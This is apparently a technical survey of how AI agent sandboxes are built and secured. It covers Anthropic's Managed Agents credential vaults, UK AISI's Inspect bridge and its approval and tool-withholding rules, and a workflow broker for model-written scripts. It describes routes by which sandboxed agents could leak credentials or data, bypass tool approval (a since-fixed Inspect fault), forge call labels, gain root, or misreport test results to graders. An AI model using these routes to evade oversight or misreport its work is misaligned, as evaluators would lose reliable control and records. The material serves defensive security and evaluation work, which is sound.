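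When a container failed, though, the session was lost. When one stopped responding, the engineers had only a stream of events to examine, in which a fault in the harness looked the same as a lost network packet or a dead container. To find the cause, they had to open a shell in the container, which often held a customer's data, and in practice this ruled out much debugging. The engineers had also written the harness on the assumption that everything Claude worked on was in the same container, so customers who wanted Claude to use systems in their private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

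Claude's code ran in the same environment as the credentials, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment variables. An attacker who obtained the tokens could then start new sessions without the original restrictions. The engineers considered issuing tokens with narrower permissions, but that would have meant relying on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, and they expected such assumptions to fail as models improved.

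### A harness outside the sandbox

In Managed Agents, the harness no longer runs inside the container. It uses the sandbox like any other tool, by sending a name and an input and receiving a string. If the container fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude, which can ask for a new container. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the session log and continues from the last event.

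Because the log is outside the sandbox, hostile code can't erase the record of the commands that started it, a security advantage that the engineers don't emphasize. But the logged output still comes from the guest, so anyone who reads it later should treat it as untrusted, like the entries that Tracekit Box labels that way.

The returned string can still carry a prompt injection to Claude, as printed output can in a recursive language model.

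### Keys the guest can use but not read

The new design keeps credentials out of the sandbox. For services that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to models, Anthropic stores the access tokens in a vault. Claude's tool calls go to a proxy, which identifies the session, fetches the matching token and contacts the service without exposing the token to the harness.

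The original post describes a different method for code repositories. The service uses a repository's token to copy the repository into the sandbox at the start and "wire it into the local git remote", the setting that tells git where to send changes. Ordinary git settings can contain a readable token, so this description leaves some doubt about how the guest is kept from reading it. Anthropic's later *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes repository tokens as also being in the vault, with a proxy that fetches them on demand.

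Many command-line programs expect a key in an environment variable. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a way to run them without exposing the key. The variable in the sandbox contains only a placeholder. When a request leaves the sandbox for an approved domain, the service replaces the placeholder with the real key. If hostile code sends the variable's contents elsewhere, the recipient gets only the placeholder.

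According to Anthropic's *Credentials*, the developer can allow this replacement for a list of up to 16 hosts or for any host that the sandbox can contact. The developer also chooses whether to replace placeholders in a request's headers, its body or both. The narrowest setting is usually best because websites often store and display text from the body of a request, which could reveal the key.

Hostile code can still use a key that it can't read. If the key permits deleting customer records, code in the sandbox can delete them for as long as the session lasts. The developer should therefore issue a key with few permissions even though it is in a vault. The vault's main benefit is that an attacker can't copy the key and continue from another machine, as would be possible with RLM's local environment.

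Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warns that anyone with an API key for a workspace can attach any of that workspace's vaults to a new session. Suppose a developer keeps one vault for each customer. If the developer's server accepts a vault ID from a customer's browser without checking that the vault belongs to that customer, one customer could start an agent with another's credentials.

### The sandbox's network

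A Managed Agents sandbox can have network access, unlike the container for programmatic tool calling. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* recommends the limited mode, which blocks every host the developer hasn't allowed. In the unrestricted mode, the sandbox can contact almost any site, and shell commands run without approval by default. Anthropic warns that "Model behavior is not a security control" and tells developers to rely on network settings and permissions.

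An allowlist can be broader than it appears. Many tasks need package managers to install software, but the setting that allows them also allows access to GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, which accept uploads as well as downloads. Pluto Security, a security company, tried several ways around the limited mode and found them all blocked, but it noted that the sandbox may also be able to reach some Anthropic servers that aren't on the developer's list.

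Customers can run the sandbox on their own machines while Anthropic runs the harness. They then control the sandbox's network traffic, but Claude's web search and page-fetching tools still run on Anthropic's servers, outside the customer's firewall. Sandboxed code with no internet access could therefore leak confidential text by printing output that leads Claude to include the text in the address of a page it fetches. Customers can prevent most such leaks by separately limiting those tools to particular domains.

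In this arrangement, a program called a worker collects tasks from Anthropic's queue and returns the results. The worker needs a key that covers every session in its environment. Anthropic's *Security model* therefore advises customers who run untrusted code to create a separate workspace and environment for each trust boundary, so that a stolen key exposes only one user's sessions. Anthropic doesn't inspect the customer's sandbox and can't isolate the tools inside it from one another.

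In November 2026, Anthropic began a private beta in which customers can also run the rest of the system. This includes the harness, credentials and session history, according to *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### A faster first word

Moving the harness also reduced delays. Previously, every session had to wait for a container to start, copy the repository and load pending events, even if Claude never ran any code. Now Claude can start as soon as the harness has read the log. Anthropic reports that the median time to the first token of a response fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile time, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%.

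Anthropic gives only percentages, but a drop of this size would cut a median wait of five seconds to two. The measurement ends at the first token. A session that needs the sandbox may still have to wait for it later, so the time to finish a coding task has probably improved much less.

### Code Mode: access through objects

Cloudflare, which runs other companies' programs on its network, took a different approach with Code Mode in September 2025. Varda and Pai explain in *Code Mode* that the model writes TypeScript code, which runs in an isolate, a lightweight JavaScript environment that starts in a few milliseconds. The standard functions for contacting the internet produce errors. Instead, the host provides objects called bindings, each representing a connected service. When the code calls a binding, the request goes to a supervisor outside the sandbox, which adds the access token and forwards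 it. Bindings work much like Hardy's capabilities. Varda and Pai prefer them to network filters because a supervisor often can't tell which traffic a service legitimately needs, and the model can't easily predict what a filter will block. They also argue that the code can't leak the access token because it never receives it. However, the design's safety depends on what each binding can do. The service in their example includes a tool that fetches any web address, so code with that binding could still send data to the internet.

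## Inspect's bridge between a sandboxed agent and the host

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) develops Inspect, a framework for testing language models. An evaluator writes tasks, and Inspect runs a model on them, records what happens and scores the results. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, runs Inspect inside its own platform, Hawk. Some evaluations test whether a model can break into computers, and may use a model without safeguards, so an evaluator may deliberately run hostile code in the sandbox.

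Evaluators often want to test finished products such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, which are command-line coding agents. These programs normally contact a model provider over the internet with an API key. If the evaluator put a key and a network connection in the sandbox, the agent under test would control both. Inspect's `sandbox_agent_bridge()` function lets the agent run unmodified in the sandbox without either. The agent sends its requests to a local proxy as if it were the provider, and the host makes the real call with its own key.

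The guest in a recursive language model can send the host little more than a string, but a guest using Inspect's bridge sends a complete API request. In that request, it can also name a model, choose a price tier, link to an image or ask the provider to search the web. The host has to decide which of these choices to honour.

### The route of a request

According to UK AISI's *Agent Bridge*, the proxy listens on port 13131 of the sandbox's loopback interface, an internal address that only programs in the same sandbox can reach. The evaluator sets an environment variable that points the agent's client library to this address. The proxy accepts two OpenAI request formats as well as Anthropic's and Google's, and it works with agents written in any programming language.

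The proxy reaches the host through a sandbox service, which UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util* describes as a set of methods that code in the sandbox can call and Inspect's main process carries out. Each service has a directory in the sandbox. By default, the host checks for new requests every 0.2 seconds for Docker and every 2 seconds for other sandboxes, though UK AISI's *Sandboxes* shows that the developers of a sandbox type can choose their own interval. The host queries the model, records the exchange and returns the reply, which the proxy delivers in the format the agent expects.

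The host therefore polls the sandbox, as it does with Daytona's interpreter. If an agent makes 300 calls in sequence, waiting for the next poll each time adds a total of about 30 seconds in Docker and five minutes at the 2-second interval.

Only root (the administrator account) and the user account that runs the service can open the service's directory. Since September 2026, a service has also refused to start if the directory already exists with the wrong owner or permissions. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records an earlier fix to the same channel. When a service method failed, the host used to send the sandbox a traceback, a debugging record that shows the host's code at the point of failure. This exposed the host's internals to a guest that may be hostile. The host now logs the traceback itself and leaves it out of the response.

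If an agent opens a web page in a browser inside the sandbox, a script on the page could also try to contact the proxy. To guard against this, the proxy accepts only JSON and never sends the headers that would permit other sites' pages to call it. The browser therefore blocks some of these requests, and the proxy rejects the rest.

The host also enforces the evaluation's budget, and refuses a model call if the task has already reached its limit on tokens or cost.

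### Model names and generation settings

The guest can put any model name in a request, but the evaluator decides which model answers. The evaluator can map particular names to models, and requests with any other name go to the model under test by default. The host logs a warning the first time it receives an unfamiliar name, and it keeps the name in the transcript, Inspect's record of the run.

Claude Code makes background calls to a smaller model. Unless the evaluator maps that model's name to a specific model, the model under test answers those calls too. This may cost more, but it keeps a second model from influencing the result. UK AISI warns evaluators not to map a name to the model that grades or monitors the agent, because the agent can call every model in the map.

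The host also drops most of the agent's generation settings, including the maximum reply length, the temperature (which controls randomness) and the amount of reasoning, and uses the evaluation's settings and the provider's defaults instead. It does this more for accuracy than security, because the agent chose these values for the model in its own configuration, and a different model may be answering. For instance, a low length limit can make a request fail if the real model spends tokens on reasoning first.

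The host keeps the parts of a request that express what the agent is trying to do, such as the system prompt, tool definitions, response format and stop sequences. An evaluator who wants to test a product with its own settings can turn on forwarding of those settings, but values in the evaluation's configuration still take precedence over the agent's.

### Headers, billing and storage

HTTP headers can change a request's price, limits or behaviour. Anthropic's `anthropic-beta` header, for example, turns on experimental features. By default, the host forwards only the header that lists the compression formats the agent can read, after removing any formats that Inspect can't decode.

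An evaluator can allow another header by listing its name and the values the agent may send. If the agent sends several values separated by commas, the host checks each one, so an unapproved value can't get through alongside an approved one. Headers that contain credentials can never be listed, so an agent with its own key can't use that key through the bridge, and every call goes through an account the evaluator chose.

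Other settings are in the body of the request. Since October 2026, the evaluation's configuration has controlled those that affect the bill, the provider's storage or what the provider's tools can reach.

| Field or option | What the host does with the agent's value |
|---|---|
| Price tier, storage of responses, automatic shortening of long conversations | Ignores it and logs a warning if it differs from the evaluation's |
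| Reference to an earlier response stored at the provider | Refuses the whole request |
| Metadata, safety identifier, prompt-cache settings, maximum number of tool calls | Forwards it |
| Domains that a web search may cover, container for the provider's code execution | Ignores it and logs a warning if it differs |
| User's location and amount of context for a web search | Forwards it if the evaluator has not set one |
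| Lower limit on searches, or a search without live web access | Applies it |

The last row follows the sensible principle that a guest may always give up authority. The row on search context is less strict than it looks, because OpenAI charges for the text a search returns. An evaluator who wants to control that cost has to set the amount of text.

The host rejects references to stored responses because the bridge doesn't store any, so the agent must send the whole conversation with each request. This also helps anyone who reads the transcript later, since the host receives the text itself rather than a pointer to a copy at the provider.

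The one exception on storage is OpenAI's tool for operating a computer, which needs the provider to store responses. Inspect turns storage on when an agent declares that tool and the evaluator hasn't set storage either way. If the evaluator has turned storage off, the host refuses the request. An evaluator who can't let the provider keep data should turn storage off explicitly.

### Links to images and files

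Provider APIs often accept a link in place of an image or document. If the host accepted such links from a sandboxed agent, Inspect or the provider would fetch the linked file outside the sandbox, with access that the guest lacks. The link could point to a website or to a file on the host. The same mistake caused DSPy's fault with image objects, where the host treated a reference as content rather than as a request to read something.

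In August 2026, AISI's developers closed this route, first for images and documents and later for other file inputs. All media in a request to the sandbox bridge must now be inline, meaning the request contains the encoded data itself. The agent loses little, because it can still encode and send any file it can read in the sandbox.

### Web search from a sandbox without a network

By default, Inspect creates Docker containers with the setting `network_mode: none`, which removes their network access. An agent in such a container can't open a web page, but it can still exchange information with the web by sending model requests through the bridge, because some model providers run tools on their own servers. For example, the agent's request can list the provider's web search as an available tool. If the model then generates a search query, the provider's servers run the search and give the results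 to the model, and the model's reply travels back through the host to the agent.

The container setting can't prevent this because, as UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains, it restricts only the processes inside the container, not the evaluation process or the model provider. A firewall around the sandbox wouldn't help either, because the only traffic that leaves is a model call that the evaluation needs. So the host has to read the request and remove the tool.

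The sandbox bridge therefore withholds four kinds of provider-run tools unless the evaluator grants them: web search, page fetching, code execution and remote MCP servers. Remote MCP servers are the broadest of these, because the provider will connect to any server address the agent names. Inspect logs a warning whenever it withholds a tool, so the evaluator can tell when a tool went unused because it was missing. Ordinary tools stay in the request because the agent runs them inside the sandbox, so they give it no new access.

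This has been the default only since 9 August 2026. Before then, an agent could still search the web after an evaluator had removed the container's network. Anyone who relies on older results from a supposedly offline agent should check whether the recorded model calls include searches, because the agent might have found a published solution to its task.

Two other defaults can undo the protection. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* is a package that offers Claude Code, Codex CLI and similar products as ready-made Inspect agents. According to UK AISI, most of these agents enable web search by default, so an evaluator who wants an offline test has to turn it off, for example with the `disallowed_tools` option in Meridian Labs' *Codex CLI*. Docker Compose also gives containers outbound internet access by default. A custom Compose file replaces Inspect's generated configuration, so it must repeat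 the `network_mode: none` line to keep the container offline.

### One execution for each proposed call

An evaluator may want the agent to use tools that run on the host, such as a search of a database that the sandbox can't reach. Inspect calls these "bridged tools". It places a small MCP server in the sandbox to present the tools to the agent and forward calls to the host.

The host runs a bridged tool only if the model proposed the call. When the model's reply contains a call to a bridged tool, the host records a grant for that tool with those arguments before it gives the reply to the agent. When the agent then requests the call, the host looks for a matching grant. If it finds one, it uses up the grant and runs the tool; otherwise, it returns an error, which the agent passes to the model.

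Suppose an evaluation tests how well an agent answers questions about the mail-order shop's refunds. The evaluator offers a tool called `find_refunds`, which takes an order number and a maximum number of results. The model's reply contains one proposed call, for order 4417 with at most five results. The host then receives three requests from the sandbox.

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
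| Order 4417, at most 5 results | Host runs the tool | The request matches the grant |
| Order 4417, at most 5 results | Host denies the call | The earlier call used up the grant |
| Order 4418, at most 5 results | Host denies the call | The model never proposed this order number |

The repeat might be innocent, since many programs try again if the connection fails before the result arrives. The agent should instead report the error to the model, which can propose the call again and so create a new grant. As with programmatic tool calling, a tool that pays refunds would still need its own check for duplicates.

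UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* defines when two sets of arguments count as the same. Field order doesn't matter, and 5 equals 5.0, because an agent may change such details when it decodes and re-encodes the data. The value `true` doesn't equal 1. Some agents add fields for their own bookkeeping and remove them before the call. The host allows this if the tool's definition forbids extra fields, since the tool couldn't have accepted them.

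A grant has no time limit. It lasts until a call uses it or the host discards it because too many unused grants have accumulated. It remains even if the model's reply never reached the agent, but it can authorize only the call that the model proposed.

The rule grew out of a fault in tool approval. An evaluator can require a person or program to approve certain tool calls, and Inspect applies this check to the model's reply before the agent receives it. If the approver rejects a call, Inspect sends the model the reason and requests another reply. However, the host treated every request that arrived on the channel as already reviewed. The service that ran bridged tools therefore accepted requests that had never appeared in a model's reply, so an agent could use a tool without the required approval. On 2 September 2026, the developers made the host deny host-tool calls that lacked approval.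 On 25 September, they added the current rule, which applies whether or not the evaluation uses approval.

A matching proposal shows that the model asked for the call, but not that the call is wise. The model may have read a prompt injection, or it may be the adversary. Approval can catch some of these cases. An approver can also change the arguments, and the grant then covers the changed version.

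The host also limits what goes in and out of a bridged tool. It first rejects arguments nested more than 100 levels deep, then looks for a grant, and then checks the remaining arguments against the tool's parameters. It truncates text results to 16 KB by default.

### Matching by description

To record a grant, the host must work out which bridged tool the model's call refers to. It can't rely on the tool's name, because agents rename tools before showing them to the model. Claude Code would present `find_refunds` from a server called `shop` as `mcp__shop__find_refunds`. Gemini CLI uses a different pattern, and some agents shorten long names or replace part of them with a code.

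For this reason, the September fix initially made the host deny legitimate calls when an agent had renamed the tool. From 17 September until the new rule arrived eight days later, the developers let bridged tools run without a matching proposal as a stopgap.

The new rule matches tools by description. The host wrote the description that the MCP server gives the agent, and the agents that Inspect supports pass it to their models unchanged. When the model proposes a call, the host finds the tool's entry in the agent's request and compares the description there with those of the bridged tools. It accepts a shortened description if at least the first 64 characters match. If an agent rewrote the descriptions, the host would deny all its calls to bridged tools.

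This method makes a tool's description part of the access control, which developers might not expect. If two bridged tools have the same description, or both have none, a proposal to call either one allows each to run once with the proposed arguments. Inspect warns the evaluator about this during setup, and giving each tool a distinct description prevents it.

Google's Antigravity agent gives the model a single function for calling bridged tools, instead of showing each tool separately. The function takes the names of a server and a tool as arguments. The host recognizes it by its name and the form of its arguments, and treats each call as a proposal to call the named tool. The host denies calls made through any other function that wraps tool calls in this way.

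### Tools called from code

The rule depends on the model writing out each tool call with its arguments. But sometimes the model writes a program that makes the calls, as in Claude's programmatic tool calling. In Codex CLI, most current GPT models also do this, writing JavaScript for a tool called `exec`, and the script calls the other tools.

If the shop's evaluation asked about 200 orders, the model might write a script that loops over them and calls `find_refunds` for each one. The model's reply would contain one proposal, for `exec`, with the script as its argument. The host would find no proposals for `find_refunds`, so it would deny all 200 calls.

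The missing proposals would be hard to derive from the script. The order numbers might come from a file that the script reads or from the result of an earlier call, so they may not exist when the model writes the code. To use such an agent with bridged tools, the evaluator has to set `require_proposal=False` for every MCP server the agent needs. Otherwise the host, which doesn't detect this situation, denies the calls and logs advice about the setting.

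With the rule off, the host runs any call that reaches the server, whether it comes from the model's script or from another program in the sandbox. Approval is also weaker, because the approver reviews the script but not the calls it makes. The tool itself has to provide the missing protection. Navid's advice to let code call only tools that are safe to run repeatedly also applies here.

### Which parts of the transcript to trust

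By default, any process in the sandbox can use the bridge, and Inspect can't distinguish the agent from other processes. A framework that gives each agent its own user account can restrict the bridge to that account, but every process within the account can still use it, and root can act as any user. UK AISI advises evaluators not to rely on a non-root account, because a capable model may obtain root in its container. Root can also interfere with the bridge inside the sandbox, including the replies the agent receives.

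These limits affect how much a reader can infer from the transcript. Inspect records model calls and bridged tools on the host, but the agent runs its own shell and file tools inside the sandbox. Evidence of their use reaches the host only in the conversation history that the agent sends with its next request.

| Entry in the transcript | Who observed the event | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
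| Model request | Inspect | It shows what reached the host, but the history in it is the agent's account |
| Model reply | Inspect | It shows what Inspect returned, which may differ from what the agent received if root interfered |
| Bridged tool call and result | Inspect | It shows what the host ran or denied |
| Shell command or file edit in the sandbox | The agent | Nothing outside the sandbox has confirmed it |

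If an agent reports that all 40 tests of a program passed, the transcript shows only that the model received this text, not that the tests ran. A model that grades the transcript can't tell from it whether the tests ran either, and UK AISI warns that graders and monitors read input that the tested model controls.

Bridged tool calls, including denied ones, have appeared as separate log entries since October 2026. Each entry records whether the call matched a proposal. If the evaluator has turned off the proposal rule, the log may link a script's call to a proposal that happened to have the same tool and arguments. Both calls still run normally, but a reader could mistake one for the other.

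UK AISI recommends using an agent built in Inspect itself, such as `react()`, when a reliable record of tool calls is needed. The agent's loop runs on the host, which sends each command into the sandbox and records it. The output of each command still comes from the sandbox, but the list of commands no longer depends on the agent reporting them accurately. However, the evaluator is then testing a different agent from the product people use.

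Approval has a similar limit, since it covers the command the agent proposes but not what the command does once it runs. It also doesn't cover web searches or code that the provider runs. Inspect refuses remote MCP servers while an approval policy is active.

For adversarial models, UK AISI advises evaluators to keep the container's network off or restrict it to the hosts the task needs, and to avoid shared folders that the guest can write to. It also suggests using gVisor or a virtual machine instead of an ordinary Docker container. These measures protect the host if the agent takes over everything in the sandbox, but they don't make the agent's reports more reliable.

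### The in-process bridge

Inspect has a second function, `agent_bridge()`, for agents written in Python. It changes the provider's client library so that requests for a model called "inspect" go to Inspect. The agent and its tools run in the same process as Inspect, with access to the host's files and network. Like the RLM library's local environment, this setup has no trust boundary, and UK AISI tells evaluators not to use it with adversarial models.

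Many of the sandbox bridge's restrictions would be pointless for an in-process agent. This agent can choose among Inspect's models by name, and the in-process bridge forwards most of the agent's headers. Provider-run web search and code execution are available by default. Inspect also reads the files and web addresses that messages refer to, which gives the agent no extra file access because it can already open any file on the host.

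The in-process bridge also drops generation settings by default, and the evaluation's configuration still controls the price tier and whether the provider stores responses. An evaluator needs these rules even when the agent is harmless, because without them two agents that are supposed to use the same model might run it with different settings and at different prices.

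## A workflow runner with no network

Suppose the mail-order shop wants pictures of four products. A model writes a script that requests them one after another from a paid image service. Three pictures arrive, but the service rejects the fourth request because it specifies an unsupported size. The model corrects the size and returns a new script. If the host runs this script from the beginning, the shop pays for the first three pictures again.

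The host could instead save each result and return it when the new script reaches the same call. But suppose the model also changed the background in the first request from white to green. If the host returns the saved picture without comparing the requests, the run appears to succeed, but the shop gets a white background instead of the green one.

*Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (Jiang, Pan and Wu, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent both errors. Inspect's host checks whether the model proposed a call, but this system's host must also determine whether it has already carried out the call.

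Other systems handle a changed request in different ways. Temporal, a workflow engine, records finished steps and supplies their results when the code runs again after an interruption. It matches steps by type and ID but doesn't compare their arguments, so a changed request can get an old result. Claude Code, which can run workflow scripts written by a model, does detect changed prompts. According to Anthropic, when a user relaunches a script, Claude Code reruns the first agent that failed or has a new prompt, along with every agent that starts after it. If the second of four parallel agents fails, the third and fourth run again even if they had finished. According to *Idempotent requests* by the payments company Stripe, its system returns an error if a client repeats a request's identifier with different parameters. Jiang and colleagues' host similarly stops the run when a request has changed.

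### A script with one way out

Each job comes with a list of permitted operations, a token budget and a limit on simultaneous calls. The model writes a script in a restricted form of Python. The script can loop, branch on earlier results and run calls in parallel, but it can act outside the sandbox only by calling `ctx.run(name, payload)`. The `name` identifies an operation, such as `image.generate`, and the `payload` contains the input.

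The script runs in a Docker container with no network, no provider credentials and a read-only root filesystem. It makes calls by exchanging size-limited files with the broker on the host. The container writes a request, and the broker carries it out and writes a reply, so neither side needs a listening port.

The Hermes agent also uses files for host calls when its scripts run in Docker or on a remote machine. Nous Research's *Code Execution (Programmatic Tool Calling)* describes similar precautions, including removing credentials from the script's environment and limiting each execution to 50 calls. But one of the seven functions available to a Hermes script runs shell commands, whereas all four operations that Jiang and colleagues' broker offers in production query models. A hostile script could still use them to send a provider any data it had received, but not to run a command on the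 host.

### One image call

Before the container starts, a source checker on the host reads the script without running it. The checker rejects imports, access to Python's internal attributes, loops without a fixed limit and certain unguarded parallel calls. The host then labels each `ctx.run` call with its position in the program and keeps a list of valid labels.

When the script requests a picture, a wrapper in the container adds the label and a nonce, a random value that the host creates for the run. The host accepts the request only if its label is on the list. The broker then checks that the job may use `image.generate` and computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the payload that changes if the payload does.

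Next, the broker looks for an existing record of the call. If the record has the same operation and digest, the broker returns the stored result without contacting the provider. If either differs, it stops the run. If there is no record, the broker notes that it is about to attempt the call, contacts the provider with the host's key, stores the result and replies to the script.

| Check | Against a hostile script | Against a costly mistake |
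|---|---|---|
| Source checker | An obstacle that a script might evade | Catches runaway loops and other forbidden code |
| Label and nonce | Little protection if the script can read the nonce | Connect each call to its record |
| Permission for the operation | Strong, because the broker enforces it outside the container | Stops calls to operations outside the job |
| Payload digest | Little, because a script that forges labels can present a call as new | Prevents an old result for a changed request |
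| Attempt record | The script can't delete it, but it doesn't restrict what the script requests | Prevents a silent repeat after a crash |
| Stored result | Doesn't restrict new requests | Avoids a second payment |

The main protections against a hostile script are the container's restrictions, the absence of credentials and the limits the host enforces. Source checks alone are weaker. RestrictedPython, an established tool for limiting what Python code can do, comes with the warning that it is "not a sandbox system". *SeqMaestro* (2026) describes similar checks for model-written code in genetics research and says that they make casual misuse difficult, but that only isolating the process stops a patient adversary.

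Jiang and colleagues found that their checker rejected an unguarded parallel call written directly but missed the same call when the script reached the function through a list. After they fixed this gap, the checker caught all 269 rule violations they had deliberately introduced into other scripts. They had derived these violations from the checker's own rules, so the result doesn't show how well it would withstand someone looking for another gap.

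### What the nonce proves

Jiang and colleagues state that only the wrapper knows the nonce and that the nonce binds each call to the host's labels. This is plausible for a script that stays within the restricted language, because such a script has no permitted way to inspect the wrapper.

However, the wrapper must be inside the container to add the nonce to outgoing requests, so the secret is on the guest's side of the trust boundary. If a script evaded the checker and read the nonce, a message with the right nonce would show only that it came from something in that run's container, not that the wrapper sent it or that the labelled line of code made the call. This is an inference from the design, not an attack that Jiang and colleagues report.

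The script could then attach any valid label to a request and misreport which loop iteration made it. It could make a repeated call look new and so incur the charge for the same picture many times. It still couldn't use an operation outside the job's permissions, and the host's budget would limit the total cost. Because the nonce stays the same for the whole run, the script would need to read it only once.

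The designers of *Airlock* likewise assume that a compromised guest can impersonate the helper programs inside it and fabricate their messages.

### Recognizing a call after a rewrite

For an honest script, the host needs a way to recognize the same call in a program that has changed. Jiang and colleagues identify a call by

*ι = (σ, π, ω)*

where *σ* is its position in the program, *π* is the parallel branch it belongs to, and *ω* counts how many times that call has already run in that branch. In a loop that requests four pictures, *ω* goes from 0 to 3. The position depends on the enclosing function and blocks, so comments and line breaks don't affect it. The payload isn't part of the identity, which allows the host to find the old record and notice that the payload has changed.

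Jiang and colleagues compared this method with three alternatives on four repairs of model-written scripts, using a simulated provider.

| How the host recognizes a call | Calls carried out | Finished calls repeated | Results from the wrong call | Runs stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, branch and count | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Operation and payload | 16 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Order of arrival | 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
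| Source line | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Four repairs are too few to estimate error rates, but they show how each method fails. For example, a script might send the same prompt twice because it needs two different pictures. If the host identifies calls by their payload, it returns the first picture both times. Jiang and colleagues built 15 tasks that needed two distinct results from identical requests. Their method passed all 15, and payload matching passed none. Both methods passed another 15 tasks in which the second request was redundant, but payload matching needed 15 calls instead of 30.

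Their method can also miss a pointless repeat. Suppose a script requests a picture three times with the same prompt, and a repair raises the limit to six. The three extra calls have new counts, so they look like new work. The broker therefore also compares their payloads with those of calls already paid for at the same position and branch. By default, it refuses to repeat an operation with side effects, such as image generation, and only logs a warning if the operation is read-only. A prompt that contains the current time would get past this check because its payload changes on every call.

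### A harmless rewrite that the host refuses

Before running a repaired script, the host checks each place in the program where a call has already finished. The call must still be there, name the same operation and use the same payload expression. The model may change the surrounding code.

In one case, four image calls ran in parallel and one failed. The model's repair moved the image call into a separate helper function, a routine way to tidy code. This left the requests and their order unchanged, but it changed the call's position, so the broker would have treated the finished calls as new and paid for them again. The host refused the script before contacting the provider. Temporal completed the same repair but repeated finished calls.

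The host refuses the move because it identifies calls by position. If it ignored position, it could accept the move, but it might then confuse two identical calls in different parts of a script.

Models often make such changes unless the prompt lists the calls to leave alone. In a test with 12 repairs per prompt, the host accepted only 3 when the prompt gave just the error message. It accepted 8 when the prompt included a list of the finished calls, though the model needed about 2.2 attempts on average instead of one. Adding an instruction not to move calls into helpers raised the number to 9, too small a difference to show that the instruction helped.

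The check before the run can't detect a payload that changes because of a value computed elsewhere in the script. Jiang and colleagues tested this by asking a model to change such a value in 20 scripts. All 20 passed that check, but the payload digest then stopped them. An engine that ignored payloads returned the old result every time.

If the shop wants a green background, the model can leave the old call in place, add a new one and use only the new picture. In a test with four images, this took two new calls, one for the replacement and one for the image that had failed, whereas running the repaired script from the beginning would have taken five.

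### Crashes and timeouts

The host may crash after the provider has made a picture but before the broker has stored it. The attempt record then shows that the call began, but not whether it finished. By default, the system does not repeat an unresolved call that has side effects. An operator can enter the result, if it is known, or mark the attempt as abandoned and allow another. If *k* calls were in progress, abandoning and retrying all of them could repeat up to *k* payments.

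Jiang and colleagues tested five variations by interrupting a real process during its calls. In one, they killed the process while three calls were running in parallel, and the system blocked all three until someone resolved them.

A timed-out request may still go through later, like the slow refund in programmatic tool calling. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services, including billing and email. When a timed-out request was still in progress, a model that checked for the request's effect found nothing and often tried again. The strongest models duplicated an action in 56% of these episodes, despite instructions to perform every action exactly once. Waiting before checking prevents duplicates only if the delay has a known limit.

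An idempotency key is an identifier that stays the same on every attempt, so the service can recognize a repeat and return the original result. When Li made every write operation accept these keys, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

Jiang and colleagues' system still needs this help from the provider. In a live test, their program stopped waiting after 0.01 seconds, recorded the call as failed and sent it again during the repair. The provider may have completed both requests. An idempotency key could have prevented a double charge, but keys can expire. Stripe may delete them after 24 hours, so an operator who resolves a crash several days later can't rely on the old key to prevent a second payment.

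### What the evaluation measured

The largest replay test started with 32 scripts that two models had written. The source checker had rejected all of them for faulty loop limits, and a model repaired each one in a single attempt. Jiang and colleagues then built records of finished calls from the original scripts and tested whether the repaired versions could reuse them. Six scripts had too few calls to test. Of the other 26, the host accepted 22 and refused 4 because a finished call was no longer in its original place.

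The 22 accepted scripts reused 258 recorded results and made 22 new calls, without repeating any recorded call. The 258 results come from only 22 scripts, so they aren't independent evidence. The rules should also prevent repeated calls, so the test mainly shows that the software follows them. The 85% acceptance rate is more useful, but the models had made these repairs before the records existed, and the scripts hadn't failed partway through paid work.

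Live tests covered that situation on a smaller scale. In one, a script requested four images in sequence, and the provider rejected the last request. Completing the job took five calls and produced four images. Running the repaired script from the beginning would have brought the totals to eight calls and seven images.

Another script requested six images in parallel, and all but the one with an empty prompt succeeded. After the repair, the system reused those five images and requested only the missing one. It made seven paid calls in total, compared with twelve for a full rerun. Jiang and colleagues count a rejected request as a paid call, so the system generated six images, compared with eleven for a full rerun. The six images cost $0.23, so reusing five of them saved about 19 cents.

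The saving grows with the number of parallel calls. If one of *N* calls fails, the system makes *N* + 1 calls in total, while a full rerun makes 2*N*. With 32 videos at the catalogue price of $0.50 each, avoiding 31 repeats would save $15.50. But when calls run in sequence, Temporal can restart from just before the failure. It needed no more calls than Jiang and colleagues' system in the sequential cases they compared.

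## An audit of agent runtimes that trusted their guests

Jiang and colleagues' broker lets a script do little except query models. OpenClaw, an assistant that people install on their own computers, gives its model access to a shell, the user's files, a web browser, stored passwords and messaging accounts. The agent's runtime, which acts as the host, is the program that turns the model's text into actions. It builds prompts, reads the model's replies, runs tools, loads skills (add-on packages, often written by strangers) and checks permissions.

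Zhang, Li and colleagues examined OpenClaw's source code for places where the runtime trusts data it shouldn't (*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, 2026). This is a different Zhang from the one who proposed recursive language models. They point out that every part of the runtime has all the user's rights, so a fault in any part can expose everything. Sound components don't prevent this, because a harmless skill can still cause damage if the runtime runs its setup code before checking permissions, and a sandbox doesn't help if the runtime looks for a tool outside it.

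### Five boundaries

Zhang and colleagues applied STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six kinds of threat, to the places where user input enters OpenClaw, where the core hands work to tools and skills, and where the agent contacts the network. At each place they asked what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation followed, and which component came between the two. They left out denial of service, which mostly appears only at runtime, and repudiation, which concerns the integrity of logs. They derived five boundaries from the remaining threats.

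| Boundary | Untrusted data | Privileged operation | What the runtime must check | Rules written (Semgrep, CodeQL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text from documents, tool results or memory | Adding text to the model's instructions or memory | Whether the text is safe to place among trusted instructions | 3, 4 |
| Execution | Arguments from the model or user | Running a command or loading a skill | Whether the argument is safe to execute | 5, 3 |
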